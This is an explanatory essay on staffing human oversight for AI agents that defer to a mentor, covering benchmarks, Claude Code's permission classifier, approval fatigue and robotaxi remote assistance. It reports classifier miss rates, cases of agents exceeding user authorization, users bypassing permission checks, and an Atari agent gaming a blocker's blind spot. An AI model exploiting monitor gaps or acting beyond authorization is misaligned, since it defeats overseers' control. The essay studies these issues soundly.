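Working agents must also notice that something is missing, which is harder than judging a prediction. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and introduced three to five gaps into each, 1,131 in all. In one database task, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" without knowing how short a quick stop was. The agents could ask questions of a language model playing the human, which supplied the missing information if a question addressed a gap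 and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

| Model | Database gaps the agent asked about | Database questions that addressed a gap | Software gaps the agent asked about | Software questions that addressed a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 35% | 26% |

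The agents asked between two and four questions for every useful one, and they still missed most of the gaps in the software tasks. With all the information supplied, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When it had to ask for what was missing, it solved 39%, the best result of the four agents. No agent solved more than 10% of the software tasks when it had to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex asked few questions because it overlooked most of what it needed to know, so its question count alone understates how much help it needed from its mentor.

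Clearing up questions before work starts would not have helped much. Without access to the database, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about only 11% of the gaps, because most became visible only during the work. The mentor therefore has to be reachable during a task.

These models were among the strongest available in early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Training also seems to help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking well, and it found more gaps, asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on one of the two kinds of task also improved its results on the other.

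Long tasks make an agent's confidence harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline using the step number alone. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared late. Even perfect calibration at every step would not determine the agent's chance of finishing a task. If each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of being right, the whole run succeeds about 60% of the time when errors are independent, but 99% of the time when all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs.

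### False alarms

Every task in HiL-Bench contained something worth asking about. In most real work, few decisions are worth asking about, so nearly all the queries can come from the detector mistakenly flagging ordinary decisions.

Suppose that 100 of the million decisions in the running example need the mentor's help. The agent's detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, producing 95 useful queries and 19,998 needless ones. The total of about 20,100 is well within the budget of 54,000, but 99.5% of the queries are needless. Answering them all takes 670 hours, of which the useful ones take just over three. The mentor sees only one real problem in about 211 queries, or roughly two in a working week.

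The share of needless queries depends on how often decisions need help. If 10,000 decisions needed help instead of 100, the same detector would produce about 29,300 queries, and about a third of them would be useful.

Designers can make a detector less sensitive, but it then misses more. Claude Code, a programming agent, originally asked its user before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that can take over these approvals. Its first stage is a quick filter with instructions to block when in doubt, and its second stage reasons at length about whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 commands from its employees' normal work, and misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. With these rates in the running example, the mentor's year would look like this:

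| Detector | False alarms | Misses | Queries a year | Mentor's hours | Missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented one above | 2% | 5% | 20,100 | 670 | 5 |
| Anthropic's quick filter | 8.5% | 6.6% | 85,100 | 2,840 | 7 |
| Both of Anthropic's stages | 0.4% | 17% | 4,080 | 136 | 17 |

The filter alone would require more than one and a half mentors. The second stage cuts the workload by 95% but more than doubles the number of misses. The last figure in the table is rough because Anthropic had only 52 dangerous cases, and the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

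In Claude Code, few of these cases reach a person. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent first looks for a safer way to do the job, and the user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

A fixed false-alarm rate also rules out a sublinear number of queries. A detector that flags 2% of ordinary decisions flags 20,000 in every million, no matter how long the agent has been working. The query rate can tend to zero only if the detector keeps improving.

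### The hours in a measured case

The two minutes per query in the running example are an assumption. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) timed a person's answers in *Trial without Error*. They trained agents to play three Atari games and declared certain outcomes catastrophic, such as the agent's paddle going near the bottom of the screen in Pong. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked dangerous actions. The researchers then trained a second network, the Blocker, to copy the person's decisions, and it took over from there.

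The agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the agent could die in more varied ways, the scheme cut the death rate by a factor of 50. An earlier Blocker for that game had failed after 16 million frames, when the agent learned to raise its score by dying in a corner of the screen where the Blocker did not recognize the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in their 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell by a factor of 20, which suggests that a few bad answers from the mentor can do a lot of damage.

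They estimate the human time with a simple formula:

time = (seconds per frame) × (frames per catastrophe) × (catastrophes the Blocker needs to see)

For Pong, this is 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The second factor, the number of frames per dangerous move, was low only because the agent was a beginner. Once it had learned to avoid dangerous moves, it attempted one in about 100,000 frames. Collecting 120 examples from an agent this careful, to teach a network one very simple rule, would take 110 days of uninterrupted watching. That is nearly 2,700 hours, or a year and a half of work for the mentor in the running example. Saunders and colleagues estimated that it would take at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, a game whose many rooms an agent might need 100 million frames to explore.

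The careful agent takes a lot of human time to supervise because nearly all of that time goes to decisions that were fine, which is also why false alarms dominate the count. In Pong, supervision also had to continue after the agent had mastered the game. The agent still attempted a catastrophe in about one game in a hundred, apparently because it forgot what it no longer experienced.

*UniIntervene++* reports that in most robot systems that learn from human corrections, the operator still has to watch the robot, decide when to step in and carry out the correction. It gives all three jobs to a second learning agent and keeps human takeover as a backup. Where a person still does the watching, the number of interventions is a poor measure of the time required, because the person is occupied throughout.

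At 0.8 seconds per answer, one mentor could give about eight million answers a year. But spotting a paddle near the edge of a screen is much easier than deciding whether a company may destroy a contract. We can learn little about answer times from the 2026 studies of language-model agents, because Trinh and colleagues used a language model in place of the human, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used decisions that people had already made. Designers will have to time their own mentors on realistic cases.

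If the mentor earns, say, $30 an hour, each two-minute answer costs $1. With the hypothetical detector, the designers pay for about 211 answers to get one that matters, so each useful answer costs them about $211.

### How accuracy changes with volume

A person who has just approved two hundred harmless requests may not look closely at the next one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are routine. Anthropic therefore commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on programming tasks without knowing what the study measured. Once in each session, the organizers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

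Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The share who refused was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the drop may be because testers who clicked without reading reached 50 requests sooner and so made up more of the group that got that far. The mentor in the 20,100-query example answers about 89 queries in a working day, so she would pass 50 before the day was over.

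Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, and the testers had approved 800 of those 937. If the classifier had only warned the testers, and they had answered as they did in the study, they would have stopped 137 commands, though an explicit warning might well have made them more careful. At the testers' early rate of 17%, the mentor would stop only 16 of the 95 dangerous decisions that the detector sends her, and at their later rate of 5%, about five. The estimate of the agent's safety would then depend much more on her attention than on the detector.

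A real mentor would probably do better. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and Anthropic was evaluating a product it wanted to make the default. The form of the question also seems to matter. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. Plans are larger decisions that come up less often, and people evidently read them.

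Users who tire of answering can also turn off the questions. Among Claude Code users, 62% had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks disabled. A query rate that looks manageable may therefore not last if most of the queries feel pointless.

### Many agents at once

Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents at once, and each asks one question an hour that takes a person two minutes to answer. Each hour's questions take 1,000 hours of work to answer, so 1,000 people have to be answering at all times.

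One question an hour is a modest rate. An agent that makes 50 decisions an hour would ask that many through false alarms alone if its detector wrongly flagged 2% of them. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate of Anthropic's full classifier, the same agents would still keep 200 people busy answering unnecessary questions.

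## Staffing a mentor who may be needed at any moment, or by many agents at once

People who answer questions for 30,000 agents have work all day. A mentor for a single agent has much less to do, but she may have to answer a question at three in the morning.

Including the detector's false alarms, the agent in the running example asks about 20,100 questions a year, which take 670 hours to answer. If any of them might need an answer immediately, someone has to be on duty for all 8,760 hours of the year. That takes about five full-time staff at 1,800 hours each, although the answers would fill little more than a third of one person's year. Whoever is on duty spends 7.6% of the time answering.

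At $30 an hour, paying a mentor only for the time spent answering costs $20,100, while keeping a mentor available at any moment costs $262,800. That raises the cost per query from $1 to about $13. If the total is divided among only the 95 queries that needed a person, each costs about $2,800.

Even five people are barely enough to keep one post staffed around the clock. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that its remote staff work 12-hour day or night shifts on three or four days a week. That averages 42 hours, so four people can fill the 168 hours in a week only if nobody takes a holiday, sick leave or a lunch break. May Mobility, another company that Markey questioned, gives its remote staff ten minutes off for every 75 minutes of work, plus half an hour for lunch. Someone else has to cover those breaks unless the vehicles can wait that long.

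A mentor can do other work between questions, provided she can drop it immediately. Designers can avoid most of the cost of keeping her on call if the agent's questions can wait until morning, and whether they can wait depends on what the agent does in the meantime.

### What the agent does while it waits

The simplest thing an agent can do while it waits for a mentor is stop. This is harmless for the archive agent because the file stays on the shelf. Koopman told Fortune that driverless cars also generally stop and ask for remote assistance when they are unsure. A car can wait for hours in a parking bay, but it blocks traffic if it stops in a junction.

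An agent can also work on something else while it waits for an answer. This is safe if the other work doesn't depend on the answer and doesn't rule out any of the possible answers. If the archive agent has asked whether a supplier's letters count as contracts, it can keep working on old invoices, but it should leave that supplier's letters alone. Waymo's cars do something similar. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, a car keeps making its own driving decisions while a request is open, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before anyone replies. It can do this partly because it asks early, sometimes about situations it could already handle with confidence.

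The remaining possibility is a default action. If nobody replies to one of Aurora's trucks, it carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. A good default is one that the mentor can undo later, so the archive agent should keep a doubtful file rather than delete it. The agent must also be able to carry out the default without the help it failed to get. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects to pulling over on these grounds, because a car that needs advice to get out of danger may need the same advice to reach the roadside. Some decisions have no safe default. If a legal deadline expires at midnight, doing nothing is as final as doing the wrong thing, so the designers have to pay for someone to be available.

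The query bounds don't account for this problem. Kosoy assumed that asking is never more dangerous than acting, and she wanted people to question that assumption. It holds for the archive agent but fails for the car in the junction. Suppose a stopped car runs a one-in-100,000 risk of causing a serious accident for each minute it waits, and going ahead without help carries a risk of one in 10,000. Asking is safer only if the answer comes within ten minutes, so a longer queue can make a safe policy unsafe.

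Christiano's worry about many well-behaved systems all blocking at once is harder to deal with, because the harm from one stopped agent can depend on how many others have stopped. Traffic can get around one stopped car, but a hundred stopped cars can close a district. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy replied that people could leave this problem to an AI. Instead of overseeing trillions of robots, they would start with a single AI project that researches how to organize the world. That might avoid the problem for the first very capable system, since there would be few copies to stop together. It doesn't help companies that already run thousands of agents and need mentors for them now.

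### How many people a queue needs

Three numbers are enough for a first estimate of how busy the team will be: how many queries arrive per hour, how many one person can answer per hour, and how many people are on duty. In the running example, 2.3 queries arrive per hour and one mentor can answer 30. Dividing the arrival rate by the answering rate gives the load, the average number of people busy answering, which is 0.076 here. Dividing the load by the number of people on duty gives the utilization, the share of time each person is busy.

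Waits depend heavily on utilization. For one mentor, if queries arrive independently at random and answer times vary widely around their average, the standard result is

average wait = (average time per answer) × utilization / (1 − utilization)

| Utilization | Average wait before a two-minute answer begins |
|---|---|
| 7.6% | 10 seconds |
| 50% | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 8 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
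| 95% | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 3.3 hours |

If every answer took exactly two minutes, these waits would be half as long. The budget of 54,000 queries a year would keep the mentor busy 100% of the time, and at that load the formula gives no finite wait because the queue keeps growing.

Some queries also wait longer than the average. With one person on duty day and night, about one query in 13 arrives while she is busy, and roughly 970 a year wait for more than a minute. A second person on duty would cut that to about 20 a year, but would require five more full-time staff, who would hardly ever have anything to do.

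Sharing a team is much cheaper. If ten such agents each had their own round-the-clock mentor, they would need about 50 staff, and the average wait would be 10 seconds. If they shared two mentors on duty at any time, they would need about ten staff, and the wait would average about 20 seconds. This works only if whoever is on duty understands all ten jobs.

Large teams gain even more from sharing. The 30,000 agents that each ask one two-minute question an hour create a load of 1,000, enough work to keep 1,000 people constantly busy. Random variation grows only with the square root of the load, which is about 32 here, so a small margin is enough. With 1,050 people on duty, about 7% of questions would wait, usually for only a few seconds, and the staff would be busy 95% of the time. If a lone mentor were that busy, questions would wait 38 minutes on average.

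All of these savings assume that agents ask questions independently of one another. If something makes all 30,000 agents ask an extra question in the same minute, 60,000 minutes of work arrive at once. The ordinary questions still occupy 1,000 of the 1,050 people, so the 50 spare people need 20 hours to clear the backlog.

### Why questions arrive together

Even a single agent's questions cluster at the beginning, because that is when it has the most to learn. When the archive agent looks for a cutoff date in files that arrive in random order, half of its roughly 28 expected questions come in the first 1,000 decisions, or the first nine hours at a million decisions a year. Designers can at least predict this burst and move much of it into a planned training period.

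A change in the environment, such as a supplier's new forms, causes a similar burst of queries without warning. Because the layout is different, the agent may treat a question the mentor has answered hundreds of times as new and ask it again.

Staffing is harder when the agents are copies of one another. They usually run the same software with the same training, so a situation that makes one ask for help will make the others ask too. If a thousand companies use the same invoice agent and a tax rule changes overnight, all thousand agents may start asking the next morning. A pooled team of mentors can't average out such a burst, because the same change makes all the mentors busy at once.

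Suppose a tenth of the running example's yearly queries, about 2,010, arrive evenly over one day. Answering them takes 67 hours. One mentor on duty around the clock answers 30 an hour, or 720 by the end of the day, which leaves 1,290 waiting. The last query to arrive waits 43 hours, and the average wait is about half that.

| People on duty | Longest wait if the queries arrive over 24 hours | Longest wait if they arrive within one hour |
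|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 hours | 66 hours |
| 2 | 9.5 hours | 33 hours |
| 3 | a few minutes | 21 hours |
| 10 | almost none | 5.7 hours |
| 67 | almost none | a few minutes |

The table leaves out ordinary queries, which would add a little to each wait. It also assumes cover at night.

Three people on duty are enough for the slower burst. To handle the faster one without delay, the company would need 67 people ready to start within minutes. Keeping that many on duty all year would take about 330 full-time staff, which no company would pay for to cover one busy hour. A company can arrange to call in extra people at short notice, but otherwise the agent's safety during a burst depends on what it does while it waits for an answer.

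### Grouping questions into sessions

A mentor with other work loses time each time a question interrupts her. An early remedy comes from robotics. According to Cohen and colleagues, Hoque and colleagues noticed in 2021 that people often find it easier to answer several questions in a row than the same questions spread over a long period. They modified an earlier imitation learner that estimated its own error and asked for help whenever the estimate rose above a threshold. Their version starts asking at the same threshold but keeps asking until the estimate drops below a second, lower one.

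Suppose the upper threshold is 5%, the lower one is 3%, and the estimated error over six decisions is 3%, 6%, 4%, 7%, 4% and 2%. The original learner asks at 6% and again at 7%, so it interrupts the mentor twice. The modified learner starts asking at 6% and stops at 2%, so it makes four queries in a row but interrupts the mentor only once.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long the mentor takes to get back into the subject. If each interruption takes five minutes of her time on top of the two-minute answer, answering the 20,100 queries one at a time takes 2,345 hours, more than one person can work in a year. If grouping raises the number of queries by half but puts five in each session, the total falls to about 1,510 hours. Grouping saves less time for a mentor who only answers queries, because she has no other work to return to.

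The experiments used environments that restart and examined one learner's interruptions, not competition between several learners. The later ThriftyDAgger also starts from a single robot and its operator. Other researchers have since studied operators who supervise several robots. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes methods from this work that rank robots by their need for attention, schedule human help in advance, or let robots bid for it.

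### Whose question should come first

Wang and colleagues study a more recent version of the problem, in which one person has delegated several tasks to AI agents and each agent is missing a piece of information. In each short time period, an agent can search existing records for that information or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question and carry on while it waits, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer itself. The person is available in only some periods and answers at most one question at a time.

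Each failed search makes another less worthwhile, because the information is less likely to be in the records. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the information, and a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of success. After one failure, the next search has a 17% chance, and after three, below 6%. The aim is to minimize the combined burden of delay, searching, interrupting the person and taking up their time with an answer.

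Wang and colleagues find that an agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking the human earlier. The person can answer while the agent does its other work, so little time is wasted. But asking earlier increases demand on the person, who may have more pressing questions to answer.

They also prove that no rule that scores each agent separately can always put the questions in the best order. A simple example shows why urgency alone is a poor guide. Suppose each answer takes the manager an hour. A laptop purchase loses $3 for every hour it is unfinished, and its agent still has two hours of other work to do. A chair purchase loses $2 an hour and needs only an answer. Answering the chair question first costs $8 in total. Answering the laptop question first costs $10, because the laptop purchase can't finish for two hours anyway. If a generator purchase that loses $10 an hour also needs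 only an answer, the manager should answer the generator question first, then the laptop question, then the chair question. By the time the manager has answered the generator question, the laptop agent has only an hour of other work left.

Finding the best order for many tasks takes too much computation, since the number of possible situations multiplies with every task. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a method that solves every pair of tasks exactly and works out how much the two delay each other by sharing a person. It uses these figures to estimate a score for each plan, where lower is better. The method is optimal when at most two questions are unresolved. When only the human can resolve the remaining questions, the plan it chooses scores at most twice the lowest possible score.

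The method's cost was on average 0.07% above the best possible across 864 invented sets of three or four tasks. It was 18% to 31% below the cost of three common rules for when to ask. Language-model agents then used the method to decide when to ask during purchasing tasks. They completed all the tasks correctly, and the method had the lowest average cost in every setting tested.

This is good evidence that a person with a few agents can save time by coordinating their questions, but weaker evidence about large teams or emergencies. The model starts with a fixed batch of tasks, so new questions don't keep arriving, and it assumes that the human's answers are always right. It also assumes that each agent's chance of finding its information is independent of the others', which excludes cases where a single problem leaves them all stuck.

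### Asking less when the queue is long

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* covers the case where new questions keep arriving. At each step, a language model may receive a question, which it answers with a confidence level. The system either accepts the answer or sends the question to a queue for human experts. It incurs a penalty for each wrong answer, each expert review, and each step that a question waits in the queue.

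The best policy is the threshold rule that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used, except that the cost of a query now includes the congestion it causes. Suppose a mistake costs 100, a review costs 1 and each step of waiting costs 1, while the experts finish one question every two steps on average. Near the end of a run, when no later questions remain, a system with an empty queue should ask an expert if the model's answer is less than 98% likely to be right. The threshold falls to 80% with nine questions already waiting and to zero with 49, at which point the system accepts whatever the model answers.

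The system's accuracy is unknown at first and can be estimated only from expert reviews, which come back late when the queue is long. Because an overly high estimate might never be corrected, the proposed algorithm, KL-PBD, uses a deliberately low one until it has enough reviews, so it requests more reviews at the beginning.

The algorithm's extra cost, compared with a system that knew its accuracy from the start, grows roughly as the square root of K × T, where K is the number of confidence levels and T is the number of steps. For ten levels and a million steps, that is about 3,200 units, ignoring constants and logarithms. When no accuracy is close to a threshold, the extra cost grows only as K × log T. The experiments used mathematics and medical exam questions. On 50,000 medical questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts finished each review before the next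 question arrived, but it was essential for keeping costs low when experts were slower.

This rule is sensible for a company that wants to minimize its average cost, but it has a serious drawback for a deferring agent that has to avoid catastrophes, because it makes the agent least cautious when the most questions are waiting. The model assumes that the mix of questions and the accuracy at each confidence level stay the same, so a long queue arises by chance and doesn't make the agent's confidence less reliable. But a real burst of questions often means that something has changed, and the agent's confidence may then no longer predict its accuracy as it did before. When the queue is full, such an agent should stop or take a safe default, if it has one, rather than act on answers it would normally have checked.

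### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best real test of these ideas, because thousands of them already share small teams of people. Waymo has published the most figures. It has roughly 70 people on duty for over 3,000 cars, and filling those posts around the clock would take about 340 full-time staff working 1,800 hours a year each. Waymo's letter describes four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, which can take over one another's work. Typical shifts overlap by an hour so that desks stay staffed at the changeover. The company uses records of requests by city and time of day to decide how many people it needs.

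The letters to Markey also describe what happens when help is short or missing:

| Company | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Aurora | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
| Motional | The car stops in a safe position, and field staff nearby may go to it |
| Tesla | As a last resort, remote staff can drive the car at up to 10 miles an hour |
| Waymo | The car finds a safe place to pull over if it loses contact |
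| Zoox | The company calls in more staff, moves requests to another centre or puts fewer robotaxis on the road |

Zoox's last option is unusual because it changes the number of agents to suit the number of people. Managers of office agents could do the same by pausing some agents when the queue reaches a set length, if the paused work can wait.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often their vehicles ask for help, so outsiders can work out only an upper limit. Keeping seventy people on duty around the clock provides 11,760 staff hours a week, and Waymo's cars give over 400,000 rides a week. The staff therefore spend at most about 1.8 minutes on each ride, on average, including time spent waiting. If an answer takes ten seconds and all 3,000 cars are on the road, each car can receive at most about eight answers an hour. The true number may be far lower. Even the upper limit is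 much less staff time than human driving takes, since a driver has to be there for the whole ride.

Waymo reports that the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds". The figures that companies gave the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey are mostly for network delay, which averaged between 100 and 300 milliseconds one way. That delay matters for steering a car remotely, but it is a tiny part of the wait if nobody is free to answer. An average can also be low even when a few people wait far too long. If a company answers a million requests in a month and 2,000 of them wait half an hour during one emergency, the monthly average rises by less than four seconds.

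The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 was an emergency of this kind. The total number of requests that day was probably manageable. If each of the 7,000 dark traffic signals that Waymo's cars crossed had needed a 30-second confirmation, a team of 70 could have done the resulting 58 hours of work in 50 minutes. But the requests came close together, and stuck cars may have made more than one request. Waymo also sends each request only to people certified for that type of task, so some staff on duty may not have been able to help.

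Cars that stopped to wait for help created hazards. According to a summary by SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, of evidence from a public hearing in March 2026, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and first responders moved at least two of the cars. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The surge in requests also slowed Waymo's answers on its hotline for emergency services, so crews had trouble reaching anyone who could move the cars.

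The cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a technology law centre, noted that staff might have to free some cars before others could move, which is difficult if remote assistance treats every car as a separate case. This is a physical version of the result Wang and colleagues proved, because the best car to help first depends on where the other cars are. Waymo told the hearing that it had since set up a way to decide which problems to deal with first.

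According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative told regulators in January that the stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", but withheld the number of stalled cars as a trade secret. At the March hearing, the company declined to tell city supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have the capacity to respond faster. Without those figures, nobody outside Waymo can calculate how many more people Waymo would have needed to prevent the backlog.

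More staff might not have been enough. The power cut also affected mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so the event that made cars request help could also stop their requests from getting through. Axios warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block roads after an earthquake, flood or fire. In such a disaster, every car may encounter something unfamiliar and lose its connection at the same time, just when people most need the roads to leave.

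A different kind of mass stop happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads and couldn't move, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino (2026) reported that some stalled on overpasses and elevated roads and trapped passengers for up to two hours. The police blamed a system failure, and there is no sign that a burst of questions caused it, so it is little help in estimating how many mentors a fleet needs. But it does show the harm Christiano had in mind, where many copies halt together in places where stopping is dangerous.

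Waymo responded to the problem of dark traffic lights mainly by having its cars request confirmation from people less often. The company had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. After the power cut, it began giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could proceed "more decisively". This should make another backlog less likely without Waymo having to hire anyone, but it also means that more cars will go through dark junctions without confirmation in the next power cut.

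## Checking whether queries fall off as the agent learns

Waymo's fix should make its cars ask less often. Designers of a deferring agent hope instead that queries will fall because the agent has learned what the mentor would say. Both declines would look the same on a chart of queries over time. A company that accepts a heavy workload in the first year, expecting it to lighten later, needs to know why queries are falling.

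### Three meanings of "falling off"

People who say that queries will fall off may mean any of these:

- A finite total: the agent makes only a limited number of queries, however long it runs.
- A vanishing rate: the share of decisions on which it asks tends to zero.
- An affordable rate: that share is low enough for the oversight budget, which in the running example means 5.4% or less.

If an agent makes a finite number of queries in total, its query rate approaches zero, but neither property guarantees that the rate will become low enough for people to handle within a useful time. An agent can also have a manageable query rate that never declines. The table below compares four hypothetical agents that each make a million decisions a year. In the table, t is the number of the decision, counted from the start.

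| Chance of a query at decision t | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 10 | Total over an endless run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% until a list of a million hypotheses runs out | 999,999 | 0 | 0 | 999,999 |
| t^(−0.1) | 279,000 | 242,000 | 201,000 | no limit |
| t^(−0.4) | 6,600 | 3,400 | 1,600 | no limit |
| 2% | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | no limit |

The agent with the finite total has by far the worst first year. The agent that always asks 2% of the time never improves, but one mentor can keep up with it forever. The agent that asks at a rate of t^(−0.1) tends toward zero queries per step, but takes about 4.7 million years to reach 5.4%.

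Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues guarantees only that the query rate tends to zero. It limits the sum of the cubed query probabilities, a property known as convergence in mean cube, and they note that this allows infinitely many queries. For the agent that queries with probability t^(−0.4) at decision t, for example, the cubes are t^(−1.2), which add up to about 5.6 over an endless run. The probabilities themselves add up to about T^0.6/0.6 after T decisions, so the agent makes about 6,600 queries in the first million decisions and 3,400 in the second, and the total grows without limit. In general, if the query probability is t^(−a), the sum of cubes is finite whenever a is above 1/3, but the number of queries is finite only if a is above 1.

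Plaut and colleagues also guarantee that the query rate approaches zero, but only across longer and longer runs, not within a single run. With their settings for a million decisions and one measurement per situation, the probability of a random query stays at 3.2% throughout the run, so a log of that run would show no decline in random queries even though the theorem holds. If the designers don't know how long the run will be, they can start with the settings for a short run and, each time that planned length is reached, switch to the settings for a run twice as long. Each switch lowers the random query rate by about 16%.

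### Reading a query log

To check for a decline, designers need a log of every decision, including the ones the agent made alone. It should record the type of task, the agent's confidence, the threshold for asking, the software version and who answered. They can then proceed as follows:

1. Plot the total number of queries so far against the total number of decisions so far, with logarithmic scales on both axes.
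2. Mark every date on which something changed, such as the tasks, the forms, the software, the threshold or the mentor.
3. Start a new count after each major change and at the end of any planned training period.
4. Estimate the slope of the latest stretch. If the total rises from Q₁ to Q₂ while the number of decisions rises from T₁ to T₂, the slope is log(Q₂/Q₁) / log(T₂/T₁).
5. Use the slope to forecast the next period, with a range.

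A slope of 1 means the query rate is constant, and a slope near zero means queries have almost stopped. The t^(−0.4) agent makes about 420 queries in its first 10,000 decisions, 1,670 in its first 100,000 and 6,630 in its first million. Each tenfold increase in decisions multiplies the total by about four, so the slope is 0.6.

Skipping step 3 can make a constant rate look like a steep decline. Suppose an agent asks about each of its first 10,000 decisions during training and about 1% of decisions after that. Between the 10,000th and the millionth decision, its total queries rise from 10,000 to 19,900, which gives a slope of 0.15. Extrapolating from that slope gives about 2,200 queries for the second year, but the agent will make 10,000.

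If the agent will make as many decisions next year as it has made so far, the forecast is the number of queries so far times (2^slope − 1). For the t^(−0.4) agent, this is about 3,400. When the designers estimate its slope from the second half of the year, random variation alone leaves an uncertainty of about ±0.03. Real queries come in clusters, so a range of 0.55 to 0.65 is safer, which gives 3,100 to 3,800 queries. If the rate stays at its current 0.4% instead of declining, the agent will make about 4,000. If the company gives it a second job that is as hard to learn as the first, that job adds about 6,600 queries, bringing the total to around 10,000. All these figures fit the budget, but plans for new work affect the forecast much more than the exact slope does.

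Designers can test their forecasts on the query log by forecasting the last three months from the earlier entries, then repeating this with several earlier cutoff dates. The typical size of the errors gives a more realistic forecast range than a formula that assumes queries are independent.

### What ends a decline

Queries most often stop declining because new tasks appear. New tasks don't break the assumptions of Cohen and colleagues' theorem, which applies to any environment. In their framework, the correct hypothesis describes what the mentor would do with every task, including tasks that haven't come up yet. Hypotheses that make the same predictions about invoices may still differ on leases, so the first leases can lead to queries. These count towards the same limit as the earlier queries, and the limit is high enough to allow many such bursts.

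One part of Plaut and colleagues' bound grows with the largest distance between any two situations the agent meets, and a new task can increase that distance. With three measurements per situation, doubling the distance makes this part eight times larger. A new task also changes the distribution of cases, so estimates that assume cases arrive at random from one fixed distribution, like the 28 queries for the archivist's cutoff date, no longer apply.

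A change in the environment can also alter the right answer to a familiar case. Suppose a new tax rule makes the mentor reject invoices she used to accept. Plaut and colleagues assume that her policy is fixed from the start and depends only on the situation. This still holds if the description of each situation includes the rule in force. If the description omits the rule, the agent sees a familiar invoice and applies the old answer without asking. Queries may then keep falling while the agent's mistakes increase.

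The same thing happens if the mentor changes her mind or someone replaces her. Cohen and colleagues' framework allows a mentor who changes over time, as long as one of the hypotheses describes the change correctly. If every hypothesis describes a mentor who never changes, realizability fails and the theorem doesn't apply.

Designers could add a hypothesis for every date on which she might change her mind. But on each of those dates, one hypothesis would disagree with the rest, and an agent that took all of them seriously would have to keep asking, which is Christiano's worst case again. Accepting some delay in noticing a change takes fewer queries. If the agent asks about a random 1% of the decisions it would otherwise make alone, and a new mentor decides one case in twenty differently, the first disagreement turns up after about 2,000 decisions on average, or less than a day in the running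 example. These random queries add up to about 10,000 a year, nearly a fifth of the budget.

### False signs of learning

Queries can also fall when the agent hasn't learned anything useful, for example because it has become overconfident. Suppose an agent asks whenever its confidence is below 95%. If its stated confidence in one kind of decision drifts from 93% to 96% while its accuracy stays the same, it stops asking about those decisions and goes on making the same mistakes. A check in the first weeks may not reveal this, since Lin and colleagues found overconfidence that appeared only late in long runs.

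Queries can also fall because the threshold for asking has risen, so the agent must be more doubtful before it asks. If an engineer changes the setting, queries in the log drop suddenly on one day. The change is harder to spot if the system adjusts its own threshold, for example by asking less when the queue is long.

Queries can also decline because the user approves everything, out of what Anthropic calls "approval fatigue". If the agent learns from the answers, it treats each careless approval as evidence that its proposal was right. Suppose the archive agent proposes to delete an old contract and the archivist approves without reading. Her answer eliminates the two hypotheses under which she keeps contracts, including the correct one. The agent will then delete every old contract without asking, and the log will look as if it learned her rule from a single query.

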